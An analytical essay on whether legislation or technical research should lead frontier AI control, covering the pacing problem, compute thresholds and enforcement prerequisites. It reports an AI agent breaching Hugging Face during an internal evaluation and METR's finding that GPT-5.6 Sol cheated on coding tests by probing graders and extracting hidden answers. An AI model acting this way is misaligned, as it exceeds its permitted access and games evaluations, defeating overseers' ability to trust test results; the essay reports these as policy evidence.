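# Can regulation alone manage advanced AI, or must scientists lead on technical control?

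## The question, the actors and the basic terms

AI governance means the laws, standards, company policies and technical safeguards that people use to try to direct artificial intelligence and limit its harms. Its most disputed part concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the frontier developers that make them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Laws on these models take years to write and apply, while the models change within months. Many of the duties a legislature might impose also depend on tests and safeguards that researchers have not yet built. Some people conclude that scientists should lead and the law should follow. Others, including many leading AI scientists, argue that research and voluntary promises achieve little without binding rules.

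Both camps want controllability, the degree to which people can direct, limit, correct and stop an AI system. Control research is the technical work meant to provide it. This includes alignment training, which shapes how a model behaves; interpretability, which studies a model's internal workings to find out what it has learned and why it acts as it does; monitoring, which tracks the system while it runs; and containment, which confines it to a closed computing environment. The work is far from finished. Common Dreams' *Facing Up to the Existential Risk of Unaligned AI* quotes Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, who wrote in September 2026 that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", meaning AI that exceeds human intelligence.

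### Three questions that often pass for one

Law tends to change more slowly than the technology it governs, which scholars call the pacing problem. One measure of AI progress is the time horizon, the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. When time horizons double within months, a statute written for last year's models can fail to cover what this year's models do. Legislators also face an evidence dilemma, because they risk writing bad rules if they act before they have enough evidence and risk allowing harm if they wait for it.

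The techniques that keep AI controllable must come from people with the necessary skill and access. They have to build safeguards and invent capability evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do, especially whether it can do something dangerous. Most of this work requires access to the models themselves, and often to their internals.

Who should decide what is safe enough is a question of authority. An evaluation might find that a model gives a novice real help towards making a pathogen in some share of trials, but it cannot determine how large a share society should accept. Expertise in machine learning gives nobody a special right to set that limit.

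Adam Schiff, a Democratic senator from California, answers the three questions differently. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) calls himself "far from an expert", says that the technology is advancing much faster than he and others first assumed, and wonders whether Congress is asleep. He nonetheless wants legislation that requires every AI company to take in independent monitors, and his MONITOR Act would put this into law. According to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, the bill would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Testing would be done by independent verification organizations (IVOs), private bodies that government licenses to assess whether a developer's safeguards are adequate. Schiff can therefore worry about the speed of law, leave technique to specialists and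 keep the decision with public authorities without contradicting himself.

Few legislators can explain how a neural network works. This is a good reason to let others design the tests, but a much weaker reason to let them choose the pass mark.

### From training run to public release

A frontier model begins with a training run, in which the developer passes enormous amounts of text and other data through a neural network on thousands of chips. This process adjusts the network's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, until the network predicts the data well. Further training rewards the model for useful behaviour and turns it into an assistant, or into an agent that carries out tasks on its own. Developers save copies during training, so evaluators can test a model before it is finished. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes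 evaluations both during and after training runs to detect threats earlier.

Rules can apply this early, usually through a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a legal duty applies. The threshold is practical because a developer can estimate the figure before training begins, but it is crude because nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do. The SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft in the US House, would go further. According to Hashim and colleagues, it would allow the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, to make companies specify and keep to limits on how fast capabilities grow, or on what goes into developing them.

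Companies then use their newest models internally for weeks or months of testing and refinement before any release, as *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) explains. During that time the model may already be writing code or acting on company systems, and the developer may be changing it continually. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) examines frontier AI rules enacted or proposed in 2025 and traces their gaps to product law, in which development ends before deployment begins and duties start when the product enters the market. A model that is still changing inside a company has no fixed version for regulators to certify, and it lacks the outward signs that a product in public use gives them.

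The AI Kill Switch Act shows how much the choice of stage matters. In July 2026 an autonomous agent built on OpenAI models breached Hugging Face, an open-source AI platform. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the breach began inside an internal evaluation and involved a model OpenAI had not released. Two days after OpenAI disclosed its part, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of the most powerful systems. The bill covers systems that cost over $100 million in computing to train, that an operator offers to others, and that brought in at least $500 million in revenue in the previous year. It might well miss a repeat of the event that prompted it, because an unreleased model has no customers and no revenue. The bill also excludes incidents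 that occur during "red-teaming or other structured testing" (red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses), though a lawyer might argue that an agent which attacks an outside company is no longer in a test.

Testing continues throughout and intensifies before release. A developer can present the results in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) notes that outside evaluators have mostly tested models through external interfaces before deployment. Such tests reveal little about how the developer monitors its own agents or what permissions it gives them, so the paper proposes placing evaluators inside the company with access close to an employee's.

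Most people imagine a regulator stepping in when a model is released. Under the scheme in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, a regulator could eventually authorise deployment or withhold permission until the developer ran more tests, added safeguards or trained the model further. After release, regulators can require incident reports or a shutdown, but how effective this is depends on how the model was released. A developer can withdraw a model it offers through its own servers, but not one whose weights it has published, because anybody may have copied them. *The Closing Window*, a study of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI development, lists the release of catastrophically dangerous models as one of the likely ways this could happen.

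A rule can also apply to the company and so cover every stage at once. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) published a proposal for this, modelled on finance and insurance, where risky products also change quickly. The proposal is based partly on the difficulty of keeping criteria for dangerous models up to date. Representative Pramila Jayapal has sketched a far more demanding version, in which Congress would have to charter any AI company valued at $1 billion or more, and the charter would need reapproval every ten years. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) reports that her framework, which is not yet a bill, does not define "AI company". Regulating companies requires that definition, although it avoids the need to define a dangerous model.

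### Who knows what, and who can compel whom

Legislatures can bind every company within their jurisdiction and punish those that disobey, but they seldom know the technology first-hand and have to assemble majorities. In the United States, Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 while Republicans kept the White House. The law firm Crowell & Moring therefore considers the scope and timing of any federal law uncertain (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026). Lau, Frame and colleagues think the states may move faster (*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

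Standards bodies, such as CEN and CENELEC in Europe and the National Institute of Standards and Technology in the United States, bring specialists together to write technical standards, which are agreed documents describing how to meet or test a requirement. A standard is not binding by itself, but it gains legal weight when a law relies on it. The EU calls standards that support its laws harmonised standards.

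Developers know the most about their own systems because they hold the weights, the training data and the records of what their agents did, and employ the staff who can interpret them. They can compel only their own organisations, which they do through self-governance, meaning rules that companies set and apply to themselves, alone or jointly, without legal compulsion. The usual instrument is a safety framework, a published policy that links levels of dangerous capability to safeguards. In September 2026 the heads of six companies signed an accord with President Trump that WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* describes as voluntary and largely about measures such as internal and external auditing. Developers' knowledge also has limits. Nat Purser, whose institute supports compulsory audits, told WPXI that it is getting harder to understand why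 the models act as they do.

University researchers used to be more central to AI research. Just Security's *The Tragedy of AI Governance* describes how fundamental research moved to corporations as it needed more data, money and computing power. Academics can still invent methods, find flaws and publish without a developer's permission, but they cannot make a company open its systems or act on their findings.

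Auditors bring testing skill and some independence from the company, but what they see depends on the terms of access. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, they may see material including source code, monitoring systems and unfinished versions of models. The blogger thezvi reproduces Apollo's conditions in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential material, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo may say so. These terms are generous by past standards, but they are contractual, and OpenAI could decline to sign another agreement.

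AI institutes, such as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and CAISI, are government bodies that test advanced models and research their risks. They have technical staff and official standing but little formal power. A US executive order of June 2026 set up a framework for developers to share models with federal evaluators, but specified that it must not be read as authorising compulsory licensing. Practice may already have gone further than the order. Hashim and colleagues wrote in December that a licensing law would in effect formalise what the administration was doing.

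The people who understand the models are thus mostly not the people with power over their makers, and this weakens the proposals of both groups. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, by Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, argues that computer scientists propose technical solutions that may be infeasible or illegal, while lawyers propose regulation that may be technically impossible.

### Regulating use and regulating development

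In *Regulating AI Development*, the physicist Koonin (2026) complains that "regulate AI" covers two different projects. One is regulating how AI is used within a country, in hiring, lending, medical diagnosis, policing or driving. He considers this feasible and already under way. The other is regulating development, the research and large-scale training that produce the next generation of models. He argues that the knowledge needed for development is public, anyone can buy the computing power, and no single jurisdiction can determine what capabilities exist in the world. When people confuse the two projects, the feasibility of regulating use makes regulating development look easier than it is.

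The dispute over law and science is mainly about how AI is developed, rather than how it is used. When a bank uses a model to refuse loans, there is an identifiable decision, a known victim and a regulator with long experience of banks. Much harmful use is already illegal, and Lawfare gives criminal impersonation, cyberattacks and the release of dangerous pathogens as examples. Lawfare also points out that putting up an apartment building attracts more public oversight than building a frontier model. A rule on development has to work before any harm occurs, and it depends on evaluations that are still being worked out and evidence held inside the company. If a system acts against its makers' wishes, there may also be no ill-intentioned user for ordinary law to punish.

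Koonin's line between using and developing AI is useful, but some activities fall on both sides of it. A developer that sets an unreleased model to work on its successor's code is using AI and developing it at the same time. Koonin's claim about feasibility concerns the power to constrain development worldwide. But within the United States, he would require developers to keep records of capabilities, safety evaluations and incidents and to open them to a government body, which is a rule on development in the ordinary sense.

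### The main positions

Five positions recur in the debate, and some people hold more than one.

- Binding law must lead, because AI safety takes more than industry self-regulation, as Wheeler argues in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*.
- Scientists must lead and law follow: Chehadé (2024), in *Scientists inspired the right guardrails for nuclear energy*, would have them design the guardrails, companies adopt these voluntarily and governments enforce them only when necessary.
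- Existing general law is enough, with industry self-regulation beside it, a view that Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality*, attribute to the libertarian writer Adam Thierer.
- Comprehensive control of development is infeasible, as Koonin maintains, because of the difficulty of verification, the self-interest of states and the breadth of AI's benefits.
- No reliable control is possible, so governments should prohibit development, at least of superintelligence.

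The last position combines pessimism about control with a call for prohibition, two views that people do not always hold together. AllMind's *Why one researcher still views AI as an existential threat to humanity* summarises Nate Soares's version of the pessimism. He contends that developers grow advanced AI systems without being able to see into them, and that such systems could come to seek resources in harmful ways because they are indifferent to people. The call for prohibition appears in the Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence, which has more than 136,000 signatures according to *AI Safety Briefing*, an anonymous document. Someone could sign the statement while expecting control research to succeed eventually.

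Prohibition also requires more of law than any other position does, because it would have to hold across borders and between rivals who suspect each other of cheating. Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible* defends the feasibility of a pause but concedes the usual objection that the United States and China desperately fear falling behind each other.

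## Why legislation falls behind AI development

Any plan for law to lead the control of AI must account for the time a legislature needs to turn a concern into an enforceable duty. This delay has several parts with different causes, and more technical knowledge would shorten only some of them.

### From a new capability to the first penalty

The legislative process starts when someone outside the developer notices that a model can do something new. *Exploring known unknowns in the AI regulatory landscape*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the time between the announcement of a capability and an official response as one of the most consequential unknowns in the field. That interval leaves out the time when the developer uses the model internally before announcing the capability.

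Officials take time to gather evidence before they legislate, and some of this delay is deliberate. Margan's article for actuaries, *The Pacing Problem Unplugged Part 1*, explains that early rules could stifle a technology while it is still developing, and that some technologies fail before they need any rules. Regulators therefore prefer to see a product widely used before deciding whether and how to regulate it. This was tolerable when industrial machines took decades to spread, but AI reaches a mass market quickly and may have changed again by the time a law is drafted.

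Drafting is slow even when officials know what they want. An American agency usually spends months or years on a proposed rule, publishes it for comment, reviews the comments and revises the text before issuing a final version. If a technology crosses several fields, as self-driving cars do, agencies must also settle which of them is responsible. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) describes how these procedures have accumulated until agencies avoid making rules at all, which administrative lawyers call ossification. The agencies instead rely on guidance and informal enforcement, which are quicker but less open to the public.

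Agreeing on a law gets harder as the industry grows. Margan describes companies that deliberately expand where the law is unclear or unfavourable, until they have enough users to lobby for the law they want. The tactic is nicknamed "Travis's law", after Travis Kalanick, the former head of Uber. A legislature has to find a majority despite this pressure, and in many systems several bodies must agree.

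After a law is enacted, there is a phase-in period during which companies prepare to comply and the regulator recruits staff. Once its enforcement powers begin, the regulator still has to investigate a breach and prove it before imposing a penalty.

### The pacing problem and Collingridge's dilemma

Lawyers were complaining that the law lagged behind technology long before frontier models existed. *Recurring Dilemmas* (Bennett Moses, 2007) discussed the familiar metaphors of law struggling to keep up. *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011) is a book about this lag, known as the pacing problem. Marchant's chapter in it, *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law* (2011), argues that technology is developing ever faster while the institutions that might oversee it are, if anything, slowing down. Some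 problems therefore fall under obsolete rules and others under none.

Marchant describes a failure in US air pollution law that had little to do with fast technology. Congress tied its requirements for cleaner air to a particular ozone standard, although the same statute required the Environmental Protection Agency to update that standard periodically. Once the agency did so, the old requirements would make no sense.

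In his classic text *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described the dilemma of control. Genus and Stirling quote the original passage in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. Collingridge argued that people could control a technology in its early stages, but they do not yet know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time they do, control "has become costly and slow". His example was the car, whose design was easy to change in 1908, when nobody could foresee the air pollution it would cause.

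The Collingridge dilemma differs from the pacing problem, although *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism* (2018) treats it as in a sense a restatement of that problem. The pacing problem is about speed. A parliament that could legislate overnight would still face the dilemma, because it would not know what to enact in a technology's early years.

Collingridge proposed ways to keep technology under control, though Genus and Stirling complain that later writers cite his dilemma and neglect these remedies. He wanted societies to keep several technical options open, prefer technologies that tolerate error, and make decisions they could later correct. On this view, many small units of production leave more room to change course than a few very large ones that depend on specialised, expensive infrastructure. Frontier AI, with its few developers and enormous data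 centres, is close to the arrangement he warned against.

Regulation has worked better in practice than the theory predicts. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a UCLA Law Review article, reviews forty years of environmental and safety regulation and finds that rules usually lag behind technology but often catch up. For example, societies began to clean up cars only after millions of polluting ones were on the road. Catching up counts as success only if no sudden or irreversible damage occurs in the meantime.

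According to the article, regulation worked best when a new technology caused harm through a familiar mechanism, as when a new factory emits known pollutants. It had more trouble when the mechanism was newly identified, or when the capability was diffuse and hard to define. Frontier AI resembles these harder cases in many ways, but it shares one advantage with nuclear power. A small number of technically competent organisations run the riskiest systems, so a regulator knows whom to watch.

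Legislators today face these difficulties as the evidence dilemma, the choice between acting in ignorance and waiting for evidence. Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Urs Gasser discuss it, without using the name, in The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* (2026). They illustrate the risk of acting in ignorance with the early railways, when authorities worried that passengers would run out of oxygen above 20 miles an hour and neglected the danger of exploding boilers. Waiting is also risky, because the technology continues to shape society ungoverned. They call the choice between the two a fallacy because it assumes that legislators get only one attempt, when a parliament can pass an imperfect law and improve it later.

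How well it works to pass a modest law early and amend it later depends on whether people can undo both bad rules and the harms those rules fail to prevent. Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser concede that governments prefer stability to revision, so a bad rule may last for years. Nobody can recall published model weights or a released pathogen. The approach is sensible for harms that society can repair, but the chance to amend a law afterwards is worth very little when the harm is irreparable.

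### The EU AI Act beside California's SB 53

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. Its draft sorted AI systems by intended use, such as hiring or policing, and had no separate rules for general-purpose models. The Council, which represents the member states, included such models in its position of 6 December 2022, six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The European Parliament added duties for "foundation models", then the usual term, in June 2023. Negotiators reached a deal that December, after France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules for the models.

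California's SB 53, a state law on frontier developers, went through much faster.

| Stage | EU AI Act | California SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal or introduction | 21 April 2021 | 7 January 2025 |
| Final adoption or signature | 21 May 2024 | 29 September 2025 |
| Entry into force | 1 August 2024 | 1 January 2026 |
| Duties on the models or their developers apply | 2 August 2025 | 1 January 2026 |
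| Enforcement powers over them begin | 2 August 2026 | 1 January 2026 |
| First step to last | about 63 months | about 12 months |

Neither total is quite fair, because the AI Act covers far more than frontier models and needed the agreement of a parliament and a council of 27 governments. The part on general-purpose models took about 38 months from Parliament's text until enforcement powers began. The slow pace also did some good. If the EU had adopted the Commission's draft within a year, its new law would have had no specific rules for the models behind ChatGPT.

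California's first attempt, SB 1047, failed. Senator Scott Wiener introduced this stricter bill in February 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, exactly a year before he signed SB 53. Counted from the first bill, the state took almost 23 months. SB 53 also requires less, mainly published safety frameworks and incident reports, and a lighter law is easier to pass. Still, 23 months is little more than a third of the European figure. A single state with one dominant party and a narrow bill can legislate on frontier AI fairly quickly.

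### What a year of delay amounts to

The time horizon gives a rough measure of how far models advance while a law is pending. If the horizon doubles every *d* months, a delay of *T* months allows *T/d* doublings, which multiplies the horizon by 2^(T/d).

Estimates of the doubling time, *d*, vary, and the later ones are shorter. METR, the research organisation that developed the measure, gave 196.5 days (about six and a half months) for its full series since 2019 in *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026). The UK AI Security Institute, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), gave 4.2 months for the horizon at which models succeed 80% of the time. Anthropic, in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), put the doubling time at roughly four months.

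If the horizon doubles every four months, it grows 8-fold in one year and 64-fold in two. At METR's full-series rate, it grows about 3.6-fold in one year and 13-fold in two. If models can complete one-hour tasks when officials start drafting a law, then two years later they would be able to complete tasks that take a skilled person about 13 hours under the slower rate, or 64 hours (eight working days) under the faster one.

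The AI Act's enforcement powers over general-purpose models also start two years after the Act entered into force. For SB 53, which took effect 94 days after it was signed, the factor is only 1.4 to 1.7.

The results from the two rates diverge quickly, reaching about 48 and 512 over three years, so the formula is a poor guide to the distant future. It also assumes that the trend continues, which is becoming hard to check because METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

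Danger depends on what the task is, who has access to the model and which safeguards surround it, so a horizon 64 times longer does not mean 64 times the risk. METR's tasks come mostly from software and related technical work, and a model still fails half of the tasks at its horizon length. Risk may also rise in steps. An improvement from ten minutes to twenty might change nothing important, while a later doubling might let an agent finish a cyberattack without help.

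The formula also does not measure how obsolete a law has become. A statute that lists the tests a developer must run could be useless after two doublings, while a duty to report serious incidents applies just as well after six.

### How compute thresholds age

Compute thresholds are the clearest example of a number written into law that loses its meaning as AI develops. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, set its reporting threshold ten times higher. Ansari (2026) points out in *Beyond Training* that neither attached any duty to inference, the computation a model performs each time somebody uses it.

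That omission matters because developers now obtain much of a model's capability at this later stage. They can let a model attempt a problem many times, reason at greater length or work in a loop with tools and a memory. In Ansari's illustrative example, a model that answers in a single pass needs 10^26 training operations to reach a certain capability. A model trained with 10^24 operations might match it with heavier inference. The second model would use only a tenth of the computation that triggers the European presumption. Developers can also stay under the threshold by fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing ones or expanding a model they already have.

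Better algorithms have a similar effect. Suppose the computation needed for a given capability halves every year. Three years after a legislature sets a threshold of 10^25 operations, a model trained with just under that amount can do what would have taken almost 8 × 10^25 operations when the legislators voted.

A fixed threshold can also become too strict. In *How Not to Embarrass the Future*, Dickinson and Frazier (2025) argue that SB 1047 and New York's RAISE Act were aimed at the very largest models, but that many more models than intended have passed their thresholds or soon will. Over time, a fixed threshold can burden ordinary large models while still missing dangerous small ones.

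*Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) explains why legislators still rely on technical thresholds. People use a general-purpose model to screen tenants, write children's stories and check computer code, and each use has its own dangers. All these uses share only technical features, such as the model's size or the computing power used to train it, which are easy to measure but poor proxies for harm. Wang and colleagues add that a compute threshold could also cover harmless work such as climate modelling.

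Good drafting addresses part of this criticism. The European presumption applies only to general-purpose models, so it doesn't cover a specialised climate model. A developer can contest the presumption, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities warrant it. Despite his objections, Ansari would keep thresholds as a first screen to identify models that need closer examination. They work well enough for that purpose, provided someone then examines those models.

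### Laws that do not mention the technology

Some critics think it is a mistake to write laws about a technology. A technology-specific law governs a particular technical method, while a technology-neutral law governs an activity or its consequences, such as fraud or discriminatory hiring, whatever tool people use. Wang and colleagues generally prefer neutral laws, partly because a technical definition encourages evasion. For example, European legislation on genetically modified crops targeted recombinant DNA technology, so seed producers turned to chemicals and radiation that cause random mutations. The resulting crops fell outside the definition, though they may pose comparable or greater risks.

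Neutral wording solves only part of the problem. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that thresholds fail largely because they are precise rules rather than broad standards. A broad standard, such as a duty to take reasonable care, goes out of date slowly because courts interpret it as cases arise, but it leaves developers unsure what to do today.

Broadly worded laws can also become outdated. The US Copyright Act of 1976 protects works in any tangible medium "now known or later developed", but Dickinson and Frazier report that courts struggle to apply it to AI.

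Dickinson and Frazier would rely mainly on the common law, the body of rules that judges develop case by case. If a chatbot produces a defamatory falsehood or an autonomous machine injures somebody, a court can ask its usual questions about defects, warnings and negligence without any change to legislation. Litigation also brings out facts that nobody drafting a statute could have anticipated. Fairfield, in *Runaway Technology*, is even more confident in the law. He regards it as a social technology for regulating behaviour as conditions change, and thinks it is often far ahead of other technology.

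Liability has serious gaps for frontier models. It usually depends on whether the defendant could foresee the harm, and the developer of a general-purpose model cannot foresee most of its uses. Wang and colleagues observe that courts do not hold the makers of telephones liable for crimes that people arrange by phone. Once another company has fine-tuned the model or built it into a product, a court must also work out whose changes led to the injury, which makes the case longer and more expensive. Compensation also comes only after the damage, and the prospect of a lawsuit is a weak safeguard against a disaster that would cost more than the developer owns.

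Wang and colleagues therefore accept technology-specific rules as a last resort, on three conditions: neutral law must be impractical for the risk; the risk must be severe, plausible and attributable to the technology itself; and the benefits of the rule must outweigh its harms. Help with making a biological weapon could plausibly meet all three, while a biased loan decision would fail the first. This division seems right, and it leaves most uses of AI to laws that need little updating. Law on frontier development still faces the pacing problem, however, because the severe risks are the ones for which legislators need technical definitions.

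### The case against hurrying

Dickinson thinks hurried law does more harm than slow law. He argues that people marvel at a new technology, then fear it, then legislate against it, as they did with the printing press, the elevator and the comic book. In his view, legislators cannot gather the detailed and shifting knowledge that good rules require, and large companies help to shape the rules. Small competitors suffer most. When Mississippi required social media platforms to verify users' ages, for example, the small network Bluesky stopped operating in the state.

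Regulatory errors can also spread and persist. Dickinson and Frazier cite a California flammability rule for furniture that effectively became a national standard and helped make potentially toxic flame retardants common before anyone understood their effects on health. They also doubt the value of compulsory audits and disclosures if a government lacks the expertise to evaluate them, in which case the paperwork gives only an appearance of oversight.

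These are good arguments against detailed early rules, but weaker arguments against all early law. A duty to keep records and report incidents supplies some of the knowledge that Dickinson says legislators lack, and a legislature can repeal it with little disruption. Panics over novels and comic books are also a weak precedent for a technology whose agents have already broken into another company's systems. Dickinson and Frazier allow for targeted, temporary statutes where a truly novel and systemic risk emerges. Their dispute with supporters of frontier AI laws is therefore largely an empirical one about whether such a risk has emerged.

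### Shortening the delay, and choosing it

*The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation* argues that the EU cannot write rules that will last, because AI develops through emergent properties, which nobody can predict. If so, legislators need rules that are easy to change. Dickinson and Frazier describe three provisions that a statute can include. A sunset clause makes the law expire unless the legislature renews it. A sunrise clause delays the law until, for example, the regulator has the staff or the tests to apply it. Retrospective review requires someone to examine whether the law worked.

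These devices reduce the harm from an outdated statute, but none of them gets a law passed sooner, and a sunrise clause deliberately lengthens the delay. Dickinson and Frazier doubt that legislators will even use such devices, since voters reward visible action more than patient revision. A sunset clause also lets opponents of a sound rule get rid of it by blocking the vote to renew it.

Laws can be updated faster when the legislature sets their purpose and delegates writing and revising the details to another body. Under the AI Act, the Commission can change the compute threshold by a delegated act, without a new law. SB 53 delegates less. From 2027 a state department must review the law's definitions every year, but it can only recommend changes to the legislature. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, argues that most work on AI governance focuses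 on what the rules should be and too little on the infrastructure for making and implementing them. Her examples of this infrastructure include registers of frontier models and of autonomous agents.

American agencies can make minor changes quickly through direct final rule-making. The agency publishes a finished rule, which takes effect unless somebody objects within a set number of days. A significant rule on frontier AI would almost certainly draw an objection. In their book, Marchant and colleagues describe a bolder idea: in 1982 the legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed that judges should update obsolete statutes. He distrusted agencies because the industries they regulate can capture them. His plan would fit poorly with the role of judges in most of continental Europe.

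The drawback of acting faster is that officials take decisions that elected representatives would otherwise debate. Such measures can also be revoked quickly. The 2023 US executive order on AI was issued without a vote in Congress, so President Trump could revoke it in January 2025 on his own authority.

Some of the delay comes from political choices rather than procedure. California's legislature passed SB 1047 within seven months of its introduction, but a veto then delayed legislation by a year. Winter and Bullock think AI will be even harder to regulate than earlier technologies, but they also cite Mario Draghi's review of European competitiveness, which urged the EU to focus on closing its innovation gap. President Trump issued an executive order seeking to override state AI laws, also for the sake of competitiveness.

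In autumn 2025, before the AI Act had taken full effect, the European Commission announced that it would revise it. The Regulatory Review reports that commentators saw American pressure behind the decision. The resulting law, the Digital Omnibus, has since postponed the Act's duties on high-risk systems. The Commission's stated reason was that the technical standards companies needed to comply were not ready.

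## What a rule needs from engineers before it can be enforced

Faster voting in Brussels would not have produced the missing standards. A legislature can quickly write "keep catastrophic risk acceptably low" into a statute, but an inspector enforcing it would not know what to examine, and a developer accused of violating it could reasonably ask how anyone had measured the risk.

### One duty and its five parts

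An inspector could not enforce that duty until someone supplied a definition of the hazard, a valid test for it, a pass mark, access to the model and a safeguard that works. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2024) surveys the research that such rules still need and lists 101 sample questions.

Legislators can decide which outcomes count as catastrophic, as SB 53 does with deaths and financial damage. But an inspector has to act before anybody dies, and so needs a threat model, an account of the steps that lead from an AI system to the harm. For a biological weapon, it would describe the attacker, the steps that person could not manage alone and the kind of help that would get them through. Reuel and colleagues found many lists of AI risks but relatively few detailed threat models. Past incidents are less informative than they could be, because the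 public databases rely on news articles and omit details such as which safeguards were running.

A valid test measures the danger it claims to measure. Most current tests are behavioural: the evaluator gives the model a task and records what it does. Success shows that the model has the ability, but failure may mean either that it lacks the ability or that the evaluator phrased the request badly. Reuel and colleagues conclude that behavioural tests can give only a lower bound on a model's potential for harm. Evaluators also can't try every input. GPT-2, a small model from 2019, could receive about 10^94 different strings of 20 tokens (words or parts of words), far more than the about 10^80 particles in the observable universe.

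The pass mark is partly a political choice about how much risk people should bear and partly a technical problem of turning that choice into a score. In aviation, regulators expect a catastrophic failure of an aircraft system to be rarer than about one in a billion flight hours, and engineers can estimate whether a design achieves this from the failure rates of its parts. Nobody has comparable figures for a neural network, and testing alone is a slow way to get them. If a model completes *n* independent trials without a dangerous failure, statisticians can say with 95% confidence only that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing a rate below one in a million would take about three million trials without a dangerous failure. Even these would prove little if real attackers chose their requests more cleverly than the evaluators did.

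Statutes often don't set the numerical thresholds that engineers need to test compliance. The AI Act requires "appropriate levels" of accuracy and robustness from high-risk systems, and *Governance-as-Code* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) points out that an engineer who wants a pass-or-fail check has to pick a figure. If that figure appears only in an internal script, the company has set its own pass mark and nobody outside can tell.

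Access is the part legislators can supply most directly, since they can require a company to admit inspectors just as they require it to admit tax auditors. Developers object that outsiders could leak trade secrets, expose personal data or weaken security. Research could ease some of these concerns. For example, cryptographic methods could divide control of a model among several parties so that it runs only if they all agree. However, Reuel and colleagues report that such methods slow the computation about a hundredfold.

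An inspector who finds a danger also needs to know what to order. Reuel and colleagues describe defences against adversarial attacks (inputs designed to make a model misbehave) as typically narrow and brittle. A model trained to refuse harmful requests may still comply if the user poses as a professional with a legitimate need. If the weights are public, anyone can retrain the model for malicious purposes, often with little data. If the model runs on the developer's own servers, the inspector could order the developer to shut it down, but this would also disrupt every business and service that depends on it.

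| Part of the duty | What legislators can supply | What research must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | The outcomes to prevent | The steps from model to harm |
| Test | A duty to test and report | A test that measures the danger |
| Pass mark | The level of risk people should accept | A score that corresponds to it |
| Access | A right to inspect | Ways to inspect without leaking secrets or data |
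| Safeguard | A duty to have one, with penalties | Evidence that it withstands attack |

### How good the tests are

Test results are unreliable even for coding and mathematics, which ought to be among the easiest abilities to test because a program either works or fails and an answer is right or wrong.

METR (2026) tried in June to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. The test consists of more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day (Transformer, *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*). METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had evaluated with the same setup. In one task the model hid code in its trial submissions to learn about the tests that would grade it. In another it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

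| How METR treats the cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts it as failure (standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discards those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts it as success | over 270 hours | – |

METR considers none of these results robust. The longest time in the table, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

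Suppose a law forbade the release of any model with a time horizon above 40 hours, a working week. GPT-5.6 Sol would be legal under METR's standard scoring method and illegal under the other two, so the choice of method would decide whether it could be released. The right choice depends on the hazard. A customer who wants working software has good reason to count cheating as failure, but an inspector who worries about agents escaping their restrictions would want to know that this one is good at finding holes in a test environment. METR still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research, basing this on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

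METR also worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. The two had an informal understanding that OpenAI would review the report only for confidential material, and the review did not change METR's conclusions. Still, METR tells readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

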